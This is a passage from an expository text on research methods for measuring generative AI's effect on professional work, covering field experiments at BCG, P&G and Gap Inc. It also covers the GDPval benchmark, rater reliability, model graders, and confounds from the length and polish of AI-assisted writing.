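Dell'Acqua and colleagues regard the agreement between business and design students as strong evidence that AI text does not systematically fool raters. The agreement is good evidence that the gain does not depend on who the raters were. But both groups read the same texts, so a feature that misled one group could also have misled the other. Testing for that requires information about the work that does not come from the raters.

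### A business case with a right answer

The other 373 consultants had up to an hour to advise the chief executive of a fictional company. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to identify the brand with the most potential for growth and suggest ways to improve it. The researchers based the case on the kind BCG uses in job interviews. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the conclusion. GPT-4 missed this when given the instructions and materials.

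BCG consultants checked whether each participant had chosen the right brand. Two other sets of raters, BCG consultants from outside the experiment and business students, scored how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was. These raters did not know which brand was correct.

| | No AI | AI | AI and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 of 129 | 35 of 119 | 50 of 125 |
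| Average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Rated coherence (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The three groups rank in opposite orders on the two yardsticks. Consultants with AI and the overview wrote the most coherent recommendations and were wrong two and a half times as often as consultants without AI.

Both falls in correctness are clearly larger than chance would explain, but their size is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 4 to 24 percentage points for AI alone and 14 to 35 points for AI with the overview. Across both AI groups, the fall averages 19 percentage points, from 84 to 65 percent. The abstract of the 2026 paper describes consultants with AI as 19 percent less likely to be correct, but the relative decline is 23 percent, the figure BCG gives in its own account.

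The consultants with AI had time left in their hour, and nobody required them to follow the AI. Most of them could presumably have solved the case without it, since 84 percent of the control group did. Most likely, many accepted an answer that looked finished.

The overview may have made this worse. On the product task, it raised scores slightly and, according to the 2023 working paper, led consultants to copy more of GPT-4's output. On the business case, consultants with the overview were right less often than those with AI alone, though the evidence for a difference is borderline (p = 0.08). If the effect is real, training that improves ratings on one task can increase errors on another.

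This was a single case, designed so that one model would get it wrong, and a newer model may well detect the clue in the interviews. "Correct" here means matching the answer that the case's designers built into the materials. No real company invested in the brand to see whether it would grow.

### Coherent and wrong

Coherence ratings rose with AI use even among wrong recommendations. In the control group, wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 and right ones 6.0. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that AI raised the coherence ratings of wrong recommendations by 1.8 points without the overview and 1.4 points with it. Adding these estimates to the control average puts wrong recommendations written with AI at around 7, about a point above right recommendations written without it.

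The estimates for wrong answers are less certain than the overall gain. Random assignment made the three groups comparable, but not the subsets of each group that failed. The 20 consultants who failed without AI probably included the weakest. The 85 who failed with AI must have included many who would have been right on their own, and who may also write better. The researchers adjusted for coherence on the baseline task, which should remove part of this difference. But with only 105 wrong answers, the confidence intervals still run from almost nothing to about 3 points.

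The raters judged how well participants argued for their recommendations, and by that standard the scores may be accurate even when the recommendation was wrong. Nobody had asked the raters which brand was correct or given them the means to find out, so they were not mistaking wrong answers for right ones.

A high coherence score is weak evidence that the advice is good, even when people work without AI. In the control group, right recommendations scored only 0.6 points higher than wrong ones. That gap is small next to the standard deviation of 2.2 and could be due to chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone choosing the more coherent of one right and one wrong recommendation would be correct about 58 percent of the time.

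A client who pays for advice is in much the same position as these raters. The client doesn't have the answer either, and has to judge the recommendation partly by how well the consultant argues for it. Real clients do have some advantages. They know their own company, they can question the consultant, and they may remember what their own staff said in the interviews. But a more persuasive report also makes them more likely to act on it, which is harmful if the report is wrong. In simplified form:

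value of advice = chance that the client follows it × (chance it is right × gain if right − chance it is wrong × loss if wrong)

Suppose clients lose as much by following wrong advice as they gain by following right advice, and set both amounts at 1. The term in brackets is then 0.84 − 0.16, or about 0.69 using unrounded figures, for consultants without AI, and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for those with AI and the overview. Clients would have to follow the second group's advice more than three times as often to benefit equally. If they followed at least 30 percent of the advice written without AI, no increase in persuasiveness could make up for the errors.

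### When AI fails alone but still helps

A later trial at BCG shows that researchers cannot predict the effect of AI on a task just by checking whether the AI can do it alone. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report on 573 consultants who attempted data science tasks, most of them with little or no training in the field. The designers built the tasks so that GPT-4 would get them wrong unless a person guided it, yet consultants with GPT-4 did much better than those without it.

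The trial took place in March and April 2024. The treatment group received ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a short training session. The control group received training of the same length on Google and websites that programmers use for help. Each consultant did two of three 90-minute tasks: cleaning and combining data in Python, answering questions about statistics, and building a model to judge how predictable football matches were. For comparison, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

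*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, gives each group's average scores. On the coding task, consultants without AI scored 63 percentage points below the data scientists, and those with AI scored 14 points below. The gap was 32 points without AI and 12 with it on the statistics task, and 43 and 26 on the prediction task. The earlier version concluded that consultants with AI had done as well as the data scientists on the coding task, because the confidence interval included the data scientists' average. The newer version rejects the idea that consultants with AI performed as well as experts.

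Wiles and colleagues assigned 986 people, but only 53 percent of the treatment group and 46 percent of the control group finished both tasks. The main gains remained significant when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about the treatment group's extra finishers.

GPT-4 could solve neither the business case nor the data science tasks alone, but the consultants were better at the business case. Without AI, 84 percent of them solved it, so relying on GPT-4 mostly risked replacing good judgement. Few of them could write Python, so even a flawed draft from GPT-4 helped them with the data science tasks. A pretest for choosing a task therefore needs to measure both how well the AI does without people and how well the people do without AI.

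The type of task matters for similar reasons. The literature review in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes generative AI as broadly applicable but shallow, used mostly to create, process and communicate information and less to do a piece of work from start to finish. Much professional work mixes these elements. The BCG case required consultants to find a clue and then write a recommendation, and AI had opposite effects on the two parts.

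Using GPT-4 did not teach people where it fails. After the tasks, the consultants estimated how likely it was to solve various problems. Those who had just used it gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group's for all four problems it could not solve. The GPT-4 users also did no better than the control group on technical questions they had to answer without ChatGPT. Researchers therefore can't rely on participants to report which parts of their work the AI got wrong.

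### Partial credit and expert benchmarks

The data science trial had objective scoring, but its results depend heavily on what counts as success. In the coding task, consultants had to complete ten steps correctly to find the five customers with the highest average costs. AI raised the share of correct steps by 49 percentage points. But of the consultants who submitted the task, only five of 167 in the treatment group (3 percent) got everything right, compared with none of 133 in the control group.

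The figure for correct steps is useful to a manager who plans to have a data scientist finish the work, because a draft with most of the steps right saves time. If the manager plans to send the list straight to the sales department, the final answer is what matters, and it was wrong in 97 percent of the submissions made with AI.

The prediction task used yet another standard. Because several methods could be valid, the researchers scored each consultant by how close their figures came to those of the nearest data scientist. This is a reasonable way to test whether a consultant can stand in for a data scientist, but a consultant who found a better method than any of the data scientists would have lost points for it.

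### Scoring the checkable part separately

When part of a task has a right answer, researchers should score that part separately. In the BCG study, this took one extra judgement per recommendation. Without it, the researchers would have reported a large improvement on a task where AI made consultants give wrong answers more often.

The researchers should write the answer key before they see any of the work, and the people who apply it should not know who used AI. Other raters can then judge the writing without the key, so that knowing the conclusion is wrong does not affect their opinion of the argument. The score also needs an accurate name. The 2023 working paper called the raters' score on the business case "recommendation quality", and the 2026 version calls the same score "subjective coherence quality". A reader could easily conclude from the first name that AI improved the advice.

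Combining the two scores into one would hide the conflict. Suppose a correct recommendation earns 10 points, a wrong one earns 0, and researchers take a weighted average of this and the coherence score. If correctness counts for half, the consultants without AI score higher, with 7.2 points against 6.7 for those with AI and the overview. If it counts for a quarter, they score lower, with 6.5 against 7.0. The two groups tie when correctness counts for about 38 percent, and the data can't determine the right weight. A client who would lose a lot of money on the wrong brand would choose a very different weight from a manager who will check the analysis anyway, and each can apply their own only if the study reports both scores.

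Even open-ended work usually contains something that can be checked. A researcher could have looked up a few factual claims from each short report in Noy and Zhang's study, which would have taken much less work than checking them all. For a P&G proposal, an employee could check whether a competitor already sells the product, whether the costs add up and whether the factory could make the package. These checks can't show whether the product will sell, but they can find problems that a high quality score would not reveal.

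## Building the expert rating: raters, scales, averages and model graders

Raters judge the parts of a task that researchers can't check against an answer key. Researchers choose the raters, decide what to tell them, write the questions they answer and combine their answers into one number. Each choice can change the reported effect of AI even if the work stays the same.

### Who counts as an expert

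An expert is someone who knows enough to answer the question on the scoring sheet, so the right raters depend on the question. A business student can tell whether a press release is clear, but only someone who has worked with shoe factories can tell whether they could make a particular sole. A parent who buys diapers every week may know better than either of them whether a new kind would sell.

A company's own managers know what its factories can make and what its customers have already rejected. They also decide which proposals go ahead, so their scores would probably best predict which ones are chosen. But their time is expensive, and they may recognize a colleague's project or favor ideas that suit their own department. Outside specialists, such as the design students who re-scored the work from BCG, know the craft but not the company. Business students are easy to recruit but usually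 know less about either.

P&G's managers approved the scoring procedure, but outsiders did the scoring. *The Cybernetic Teammate* calls these raters experts because they had backgrounds in business and technology. It also mentions that the best ideas were good enough to enter the company's real innovation pipeline. Somebody at P&G presumably made that judgement, but the article doesn't report how often ideas from each of the four conditions passed it, which would have been very useful to know.

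For the product task at BCG, Dell'Acqua and colleagues hired ten MBA students and gave each a different set of the 18 questions. If a harsh rater reads every consultant's answer to a question, all the groups' averages fall by the same amount and the differences between them don't change. A harsh rater who reads mostly one group's work will distort the comparison, so researchers should divide each group's work evenly among the raters.

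### Blind and independent judgements

A rater who knows that AI helped to write a text may mark it up or down for that reason alone, so researchers usually don't tell raters which texts those are. They should also keep raters from seeing one another's scores, because three raters who have discussed the work provide little more information than one.

Raters' time limits and pay also matter. In the BCG experiment, researchers gave raters unlimited time, so they didn't have to rush through longer answers. Noy and Zhang offered a bonus to raters whose grades agreed with those of others. This discourages careless grading, but it also rewards raters for guessing what others will think. A rater who sees merit in an unusual text earns more by giving it the ordinary grade that others will probably give. The bonus may therefore have raised agreement among raters without making their grades more accurate.

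### Amabile's consensual assessment technique

The psychologist Teresa Amabile set out the reasoning behind this kind of scoring in 1982. Psychologists wanted to study what makes people more or less creative, but they had no accepted test of whether a drawing or poem was creative. Amabile proposed that a product is creative to the extent that people who know the field, working independently, agree that it is. She called the method the consensual assessment technique. In some of her studies, children made paper collages and artists scored them.

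The judges need experience in the field, but they receive no training or list of criteria, because agreement that came from shared instructions would show only that the judges had followed them. They rate the works relative to one another, not against the best work in the field, and each judge sees the works in a different random order. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether they distinguish creativity from good execution.

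Amabile defines creativity as what suitable judges independently agree is creative. If artists pick out the same collages without discussing them, their judgements have a common basis, and it is hard to say what creativity would be apart from such judgements. The obvious objection is that opinion across a whole field can change. Critics have collectively dismissed painters whom later critics admired, and by this definition the paintings became creative only when opinion changed. The definition still works for a researcher comparing two groups of collages made in the same month.

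The argument does not apply to market value. A toothbrush's sales do not depend on what a panel thinks of the proposal, so even a unanimous panel can be wrong about them.

### One overall score or several

Amabile gave her judges no criteria, but researchers who study AI often use a rubric, which is a list of what earns points. The BCG rubrics had a single criterion for each question. An experiment at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. used a more detailed rubric, which gave half a point each for describing an opportunity clearly, naming a specific system or person, detailing the impact and assessing feasibility.

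A rubric shows why a document earned its score, and raters should find it easier to agree on whether a plan names a specific system than on whether it is good. But a rubric gives no credit for strengths its designers did not anticipate. It may also favor AI, since a chatbot can easily produce a paragraph for every item a reader might expect. A single overall score lets raters reward unusual strengths, but it doesn't show which strengths they rewarded.

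The raters at P&G scored proposals from 1 to 10 on quality, novelty, feasibility, impact and business potential. Proposals made with AI scored higher on quality, and the scores for novelty, impact and business potential closely followed the same pattern. Feasibility scores did not differ significantly between the conditions.

The three matching results add less support than they seem to, because the same people gave all five scores during the same evaluation. A rater who likes a proposal tends to score it higher on every dimension, which psychologists call the halo effect. Combining the dimensions into an index also reproduced the main result, as one would expect if a general impression influenced every score.

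The result for feasibility is more interesting, because the raters seem to have judged it at least partly separately from the ideas' other qualities. Perhaps AI made the ideas more attractive without making them easier to carry out. Or the raters may not have been able to tell what P&G could manufacture. A company would want to know which explanation is right, since an attractive proposal has no market value if the factory cannot make the product.

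The "business potential" score is the raters' opinion of that value. They read a proposal and guessed how well the product might do. No customers had seen the product, and no retailer had agreed to stock it. The guesses may be good, but they are not evidence of how much money the product would make. If scores for business potential and quality rise together, that shows that people who like a proposal also expect it to succeed.

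### Scales and side-by-side comparisons

On a scale from 1 to 10, one rater may give a 7 to work that another would give a 5. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing raters two pieces of work and asking which is better. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that one side wins. If scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, a difference of 0.37 SD, like the one between individuals with and without AI at P&G, corresponds to a win rate of about 60 percent.

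OpenAI uses such comparisons in GDPval, a set of professional tasks for testing AI models (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. GDPval compares a model working alone with a professional working alone, which most field experiments don't do. It is not a field experiment itself, because nobody assigns workers to use AI.

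The experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a preference for the AI's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional's work as 0, and calculated:

agreement = 1 − the difference between two experts' verdicts

These experienced professionals agreed with each other 71 percent of the time on average. Chance agreement would be 50 percent, so they were a little over 40 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In a further test, Patwardhan and colleagues showed new experts the cases in which raters had preferred a professional's work to that of the model GPT-5. About 23 percent of the new ratings favored GPT-5's work.

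In a win rate, a narrow loss and a catastrophic failure count the same, though an employer would care very much about the difference. In the same test, raters most often judged GPT-5's losing work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They judged it bad or worse in about 29 percent of ratings, including about 3 percent in which they judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer.

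Blinding was also imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the files but left each model's recognizable style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert who recognized the AI could have let that influence the ranking.

GDPval prices each task by multiplying the hours a professional would need by the median wage in the occupation. The average for the 220 tasks was $398. This is roughly what the labor costs, and the result may be worth far more or far less to a client.

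The published GDPval scores are now mostly of historical interest. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in a more recent test the research institute Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Judging work against a standard can give a different result from comparing it with a rival's, because a model's work may be better than one particular professional's and still be something an employer would send back, or worse and still be usable.

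### How many raters

Raters who disagree as often as GDPval's experts do give noisy scores, and averaging several scores reduces the noise. To work out how many are enough, researchers first need to measure how far raters agree. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between works ÷ (variance between works + variance from raters' disagreement)

Suppose single scores have a standard deviation of 2, and therefore a variance of 2² = 4. If 1.2 of this variance comes from differences between the works and 2.8 from disagreement about the same work, the intraclass correlation, which is the reliability of a single rater, is 1.2 ÷ 4 = 0.3. The correlation would be 1 if raters always gave the same work the same score, and 0 if their scores had nothing to do with which work they were reading.

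Some versions of the agreement measure count it as disagreement when one rater is consistently stricter than another, while others ignore this as long as both rank the works in the same order. Differences in strictness matter when different raters score different works, because they add noise to the comparison.

Averaging the scores of several raters leaves the differences between the works intact and divides the variance from disagreement by the number of raters. With three raters, the 2.8 becomes 0.93, and reliability rises to 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.93) = 0.56. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer directly:

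reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. With r = 0.3, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.9 ÷ 1.6 = 0.56, and the average of ten has a reliability of 3 ÷ 3.7 = 0.81. Reaching 0.9 would take 21 raters. In Noy and Zhang's study, pairs of grades had a correlation of 0.44, so the average of three grades has a reliability of about 0.70.

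In the P&G experiment, each proposal received a little more than three ratings on average, but the number varied. Researchers can still compare average ratings fairly if each condition has about the same mix of proposals with few and many ratings. But a proposal with only a couple of ratings is more likely to get an extreme average by luck, which matters when researchers count the proposals in the top tenth.

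### What noise does to a comparison

Rater errors that are unrelated to the condition do not bias the estimated difference between two groups, but they make it less precise. The table assumes 150 works per group and a single-rater reliability of 0.3. The margin of error is in standard deviations of the works' underlying quality, defined as the average score each work would get from an unlimited number of such raters.

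| Raters per work | Reliability | 95 percent margin of error | Reported effect if the underlying effect is 0.50 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | ± 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.56 | ± 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.81 | ± 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 1 | ± 0.23 | 0.50 |

With one rater per work, the study could easily miss an effect of half a standard deviation. With ten, it does nearly as well as it could with perfect scores, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 150 works in each group.

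Disagreement among raters also inflates the spread of scores, so the same gain in points becomes a smaller effect in SD, as the last column shows. Two studies of equally helpful AI can report different effects because one of them hired more raters.

Going from three raters to ten improves precision as much as recruiting 44 percent more participants, and it is often cheaper. *The Cybernetic Teammate* estimates that a workshop like P&G's, with about 800 professionals, costs more than a million dollars, or well over a thousand dollars per person. But ratings can also be expensive. In GDPval, an expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average, or about $86 at median wages.

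### Why agreement does not prove validity

The intraclass correlation counts any difference between works that raters agree on as a real one. If tidy headings impress every rater, the tidiest documents will reliably get the highest scores, and the correlation will be high. In one sense, adding raters makes this worse, because the average becomes a more precise measure of tidiness.

Reliability sets an upper limit on validity. The correlation between a score and any later result, such as sales, cannot normally exceed the square root of the score's reliability. With three raters and a reliability of 0.56, that limit is 0.75. Even a perfectly reliable score may be unrelated to sales.

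Low agreement can come from good raters with different expertise. An engineer and a marketer may each judge a different part of a proposal, and their average score may then be a better guide to its quality than the scores of two marketers who agree. If researchers drop the raters who disagree most, or train them until they agree, they can raise reliability but lose useful information.

### Why effect sizes do not travel

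Readers usually compare studies by percentage gains or by effects in SD, and both depend on how the researchers built the score. Dell'Acqua and colleagues provide an unusually clear example because they had GPT-4 grade the same product-task answers that the MBA students had graded. The table shows the gain for consultants who had AI and the prompting overview.

| | MBA students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
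| Control group's average (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Gain in points | 1.48 | 1.35 |
| Gain as a share of the control average | 34% | 19% |
| The same share if the scale ran from 0 to 9 | 44% | 22% |
| Share of the distance from the control average to 10 | 26% | 46% |

The gains in points are similar in the students' and GPT-4's ratings. As a percentage of the control group's average, the usual measure, the gain is almost twice as large in the students' ratings, mostly because GPT-4 scored the control group higher than the students did. Dividing GPT-4's gain by the students' control average would give 31 percent.

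Percentages are a poor choice for ratings because a rating scale has no natural zero. Renumbering the scale to run from 0 to 9 would raise the students' figure from 34 to 44 percent without changing the answers or the raters' opinions. GPT-4's improvement was the larger one when measured as a share of the room left at the top of the scale. All of these figures are correct, but a 34 percent rise in rated quality depends on how the scale is numbered, unlike a 34 percent fall in costs.

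Effects in SD avoid the problem of the zero, but averaging many grades into each score makes them larger, as it did at BCG. The spread shrinks according to this formula:

SD of the average = SD of one grade × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k)

Here k is the number of grades and r is the average correlation between them. Averaging over 18 questions reduces the spread of scores particularly strongly, because a consultant who is weak at market analysis may write an excellent memo and end up near the middle. Suppose the correlation between grades on different questions is 0.1 and AI raises every grade by 0.5 SD. The SD of the averaged score is then 0.39 times that of a single grade, so the same improvement in grades becomes an effect of 1.29 SD on the average.

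Researchers should publish the gain in points, the standard deviation of single grades, the number of grades in each score and the correlation between those grades, so that readers can convert results between studies.

### Using a model as the grader

In the BCG experiment, GPT-4 gave higher scores than the human graders, but the direction of the result was the same. On the business case, it agreed with the human graders more than 97 percent of the time about whether an answer was correct. The P&G researchers also repeated their analyses with AI-generated scores and got consistent results. Model graders are cheap, fast and not subject to fatigue, so they are worth using as a check on human raters.

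Relying on model graders alone is riskier, because a model may favor writing that resembles its own. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an experimental grader, based on GPT-5, to make GDPval's comparisons. It agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, which they describe as only 5 points below the 71 percent agreement between two experts. But chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, so the grader's agreement above chance was about a quarter lower than the experts' (16 points versus 21). The grader also agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models often favor their own output.

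In the BCG experiment, GPT-4 graded text that it had helped to write. Comparing its scores with those given by students can't rule out a bias toward its own writing. A strong bias should have made the gain over the control group larger in GPT-4's scores than in the students'. The gain was slightly smaller in points, but GPT-4 had scored the control group so high that its scores had less room to rise.

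### The Gap Inc. experiment

The experiment at Gap Inc. relied on a model grader for its main results. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 employees in 194 pairs during a day of AI training. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot, so the experiment tested ways of using AI rather than access to it. The researchers all worked for Microsoft and did not preregister the study.

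Each pair first had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Control pairs worked however they liked. Treatment pairs had to meet over Microsoft Teams, talk the plan through, and then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. Next, the control group received ordinary training in Copilot's features, while the treatment group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", a bit like a smart intern. Everyone then worked alone on a response to three concerns about AI (privacy, job losses and energy use).

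OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini graded every document three times against a rubric, and the researchers used the median.

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that submitted a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score for the plan (out of 22) | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length of the plan | 740 words | 454 words |
| People who submitted a response | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average score for the response (out of 20) | 17.3 | 18.1 |
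| Responses with a perfect score | 76 | 67 |

The protocol group's plans scored 5 points (0.81 SD) lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.2 to 6.7 points. The participants do not seem to have noticed a problem, as the two groups reported feeling similarly productive and confident in the result. On the second task, average scores did not differ significantly, but 77 percent of the treatment group's submitted responses received perfect scores, compared with 62 percent of the other group's.

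### How far the grader agreed with people

To check the grader, Farach and colleagues had a larger model, GPT-4o, score 176 of the documents. The two models agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.92. Eight trained people then scored a sample of documents, working in pairs and without knowing which condition each document came from. Both members of a pair scored 61 of these documents, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.47.

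The models agreed with each other much more closely than the people did, but this doesn't show that they graded better. GPT-4o-mini scored the documents 4.9 points higher on average than the people did, and comparing its scores with GPT-4o's would not have revealed this. Two models from the same company are likely to share grading tendencies, so they are not independent judges in Amabile's sense.

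The grader did better at ranking. The rank correlation between its scores and the human averages was 0.79 for the plans and 0.58 for the individual responses. For the plans, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of two raters, each with a reliability of 0.47, a reliability of 0.64. This limits any correlation with that average to about 0.80, so the grader's 0.79 was close to the maximum. The appendix also lists negative values for weighted kappa, another measure of agreement, which would mean that the grader and the people agreed less than expected by chance. That is hard to reconcile with the rank correlations, and the figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

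A grader that inflates scores does little harm to a comparison if it inflates both groups' scores equally. Farach and colleagues found no significant difference in inflation between the conditions, and human raters also gave the protocol group's plans lower scores. But with 61 documents across two tasks, they could have missed a moderate difference in inflation.

The model grader's generosity did cause a problem on the second task. It gave 68 percent of the responses full marks, so its scores could not distinguish good responses from very good ones. The human raters averaged 11.8, compared with the grader's 17.3, and used much more of the scale. Researchers can catch this ceiling effect by testing the grader on a few dozen documents before the experiment starts.

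The grader's scores also rose with length, and the rank correlation for the plans was 0.65. After Farach and colleagues adjusted for word count, the protocol group's deficit shrank from 5.0 to 3.3 points. Longer plans may have deserved some of their higher scores, because over half the points were for describing up to three opportunities and three risks, and a short plan may have left some out. But the instructions were to write one page, and 740 words usually take up more than that. A manager who wanted one page might have preferred some of the plans that the grader marked down.

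### Morning, afternoon and missing documents

The experiment's main problem, which a better grader could not have solved, was that all the control pairs worked in the morning and all the treatment pairs in the afternoon. Pairs were randomly assigned to sessions, so the people in the two sessions were probably similar. But the effect of anything else that differed between the sessions, such as a slow network or a tired trainer, can't be separated from the effect of the protocol. Even thousands more pairs would not have helped with only one session per condition. It would have helped to run both conditions in separate rooms in the morning, and again in the afternoon.

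Farach and colleagues note that time of day typically changes mental performance by no more than 0.2 to 0.3 SD, far less than the 0.81 SD they found. This addresses tiredness but not technical trouble, which was common. Among the 62 protocol pairs that submitted a plan and described how they had worked, 23 never managed to meet online and only 22 followed the protocol as intended. These two groups scored almost the same on average (12.3 and 12.5), while the control pairs averaged 17.2. The pairs sorted themselves into these groups, so the comparison is weak, but it gives no sign that the protocol itself did more harm than the disruption around it.

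Missing documents affect the two tasks differently. For the plans, Farach and colleagues removed either the best or the worst control plans until both groups had the same submission rate. The deficit remained between 3.3 and 7.0 points, so dropout cannot explain it. For the individual responses, the same method gives a treatment group rate of perfect scores between 10 percentage points below and 31 above the control group's.

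The advantage disappears when the count includes all 194 people assigned to each group. 39 percent of the control group and 35 percent of the treatment group submitted a perfect response.

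## Checking whether length, polish or known AI use moved the scores

Generative AI changes how a document reads as well as what it proposes. A chatbot writes at length, organizes its text under headings and rarely misspells a word. A high score may therefore reflect a better idea, better presentation or both. Raters may also recognize the chatbot's style and let that affect their scores.

### How much longer the P&G proposals were

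The proposals at P&G differed far more in length than in quality. *The Cybernetic Teammate* gives these averages, with quality measured in SD above individuals without AI:

| | Length | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without AI | 381 words | 0 |
| Pairs without AI | 412 words | 0.24 |
| Individuals with AI | 886 words | 0.37 |
| Pairs with AI | 925 words | 0.39 |

Everyone filled in the same five-part form: a name for the idea, the recommended solution, the reasons for it, the critical work required and the resources needed. People with AI submitted more than twice as much text under these headings as people without it.

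The table is some evidence against the idea that raters simply rewarded length. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 SD higher than individuals without AI, although their proposals were only about 30 words longer. Individuals with AI wrote more than twice as much as those pairs but scored only 0.13 SD higher. However, if the extra length and polish added even 0.15 SD to their scores, individuals with AI would have had no advantage over the pairs in substance. Rater bias toward length and polish is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that one person with AI can do the work of a pair than for the claim that AI helps at all.

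### The researchers' reply

The P&G researchers raise the objection and offer three pieces of evidence against it. The first is that length and quality were unrelated among participants who had no AI. If raters rewarded length for its own sake, longer proposals should have scored higher in that group too.

This is reasonable evidence about short proposals, but the researchers need it to hold for much longer ones. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 220 words in the length of proposals written without AI. For individuals, AI added an average of 505 words, or 2.3 standard deviations, so few people without AI can have written anything as long as the average AI proposal.

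A weak relationship could also have gone unnoticed. With 269 proposals written without AI, a measured correlation of zero between length and quality would still have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.12. If the relationship were linear, a correlation of 0.12 would mean that 505 extra words raised scores by 0.12 × 2.3, or about 0.27 SD, which is almost three quarters of the gain from AI. This is close to the worst case, and scores might just as well fall at greater lengths, since raters with dozens of proposals to read may resent the long ones. The correlation among people without AI therefore can't settle whether length moved the scores.

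Length may also relate to quality differently in proposals written with and without AI. Someone who writes 600 words without help may be rambling, whereas a chatbot's 900-word text is neatly organized. It would help to know whether length and quality were related among the AI proposals, whose lengths varied about twice as much as those of the unaided ones.

Next, the researchers adjusted for typing errors, and the estimated effects hardly changed. Raters were therefore probably not mainly marking proposals down for bad spelling. But polish also includes good organization, and a chatbot can supply transitions, confident phrasing and business-plan vocabulary as well. Adjusting for typing errors does little to account for these.

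The best evidence is that AI had already raised the average quality of the five initial ideas before anyone turned one of them into a full proposal. A short idea leaves little room for headings or padding, so a higher score at that stage is more likely to reflect the idea itself. The creativity ratings at BCG fit this reading, because AI also raised the scores of single ideas there when raters were told to ignore grammar and spelling.

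How much this evidence shows depends on what the raters saw, but the article's main text does not explain who rated the initial ideas or in what form. If one participant typed "smaller refill pouch" and another pasted in a chatbot's 60-word description of the same pouch, the second would probably score higher. Presentation would then still be affecting the scores, though on a smaller scale. A word count of the initial ideas in each condition would resolve most of this doubt.

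Even if the ideas were better, the write-up may also have raised the scores. The researchers name its quality as one factor in the final result but report no separate results for it. Presentation would matter most in the write-up, and they could examine this with their existing scores by checking whether AI proposals scored higher than other proposals that started from equally rated ideas.

It seems unlikely that presentation explains the whole gain. The share that it does explain could be anywhere from nothing to a large part.

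### Why controlling for length does not settle it

An obvious remedy is to include length as a control variable in the regression, the statistical model that estimates the effect of AI. The model works out how many points usually go with each extra word, then subtracts that amount for the extra words in the AI group:

adjusted effect = difference in scores − points per word × difference in words

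The trouble is that AI caused the extra words. Suppose that half the participants in a study are hasty and half are thorough, and that raters pay no attention to length:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty people | 300 words, score 5.0 | 600 words, score 5.5 |
| Thorough people | 600 words, score 6.0 | 900 words, score 6.5 |

AI raises everyone's score by half a point. In both columns, 300 extra words also go with one extra point, because thorough people write more and have better ideas. AI adds 300 words, so the regression subtracts a full point and gives an adjusted effect of 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. Random assignment made the two groups alike, but adjusting for length undoes this by comparing proposals of equal length, which here means comparing a thorough person without AI to a hasty person with it.

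Adjusting for length can also remove real improvement, because useful content adds words. Suppose AI adds 500 words and 0.6 points, and each additional 100 words is associated with a score 0.1 points higher. The adjusted effect is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If the extra words are padding that impressed the raters, 0.1 is the right estimate of the improvement in substance. If they describe a cheaper package and the tests it would need, the right estimate is 0.6. The scores and word counts would be identical in both cases, so no regression on them can distinguish the two. The word-count adjustment in the Gap Inc. study is ambiguous for the same reason.

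Researchers can safely control for length measured before anyone received AI, such as the number of words each person wrote in a baseline task. This makes the estimate more precise, but it does not show whether the words people wrote later were padding. To test that, researchers have to change the presentation themselves.

### Limiting the words or the format

The simplest change is a word limit. If the P&G form had accepted no more than 400 words, the AI groups could not have submitted 900. The form has to enforce the limit, since the pairs at Gap Inc. had instructions to write one page and often went over it. A limit does not address differences in polish. Also, if AI helps mainly by working out details that people skip when short of time, a tight limit will cut those details and make AI look less useful than it is.

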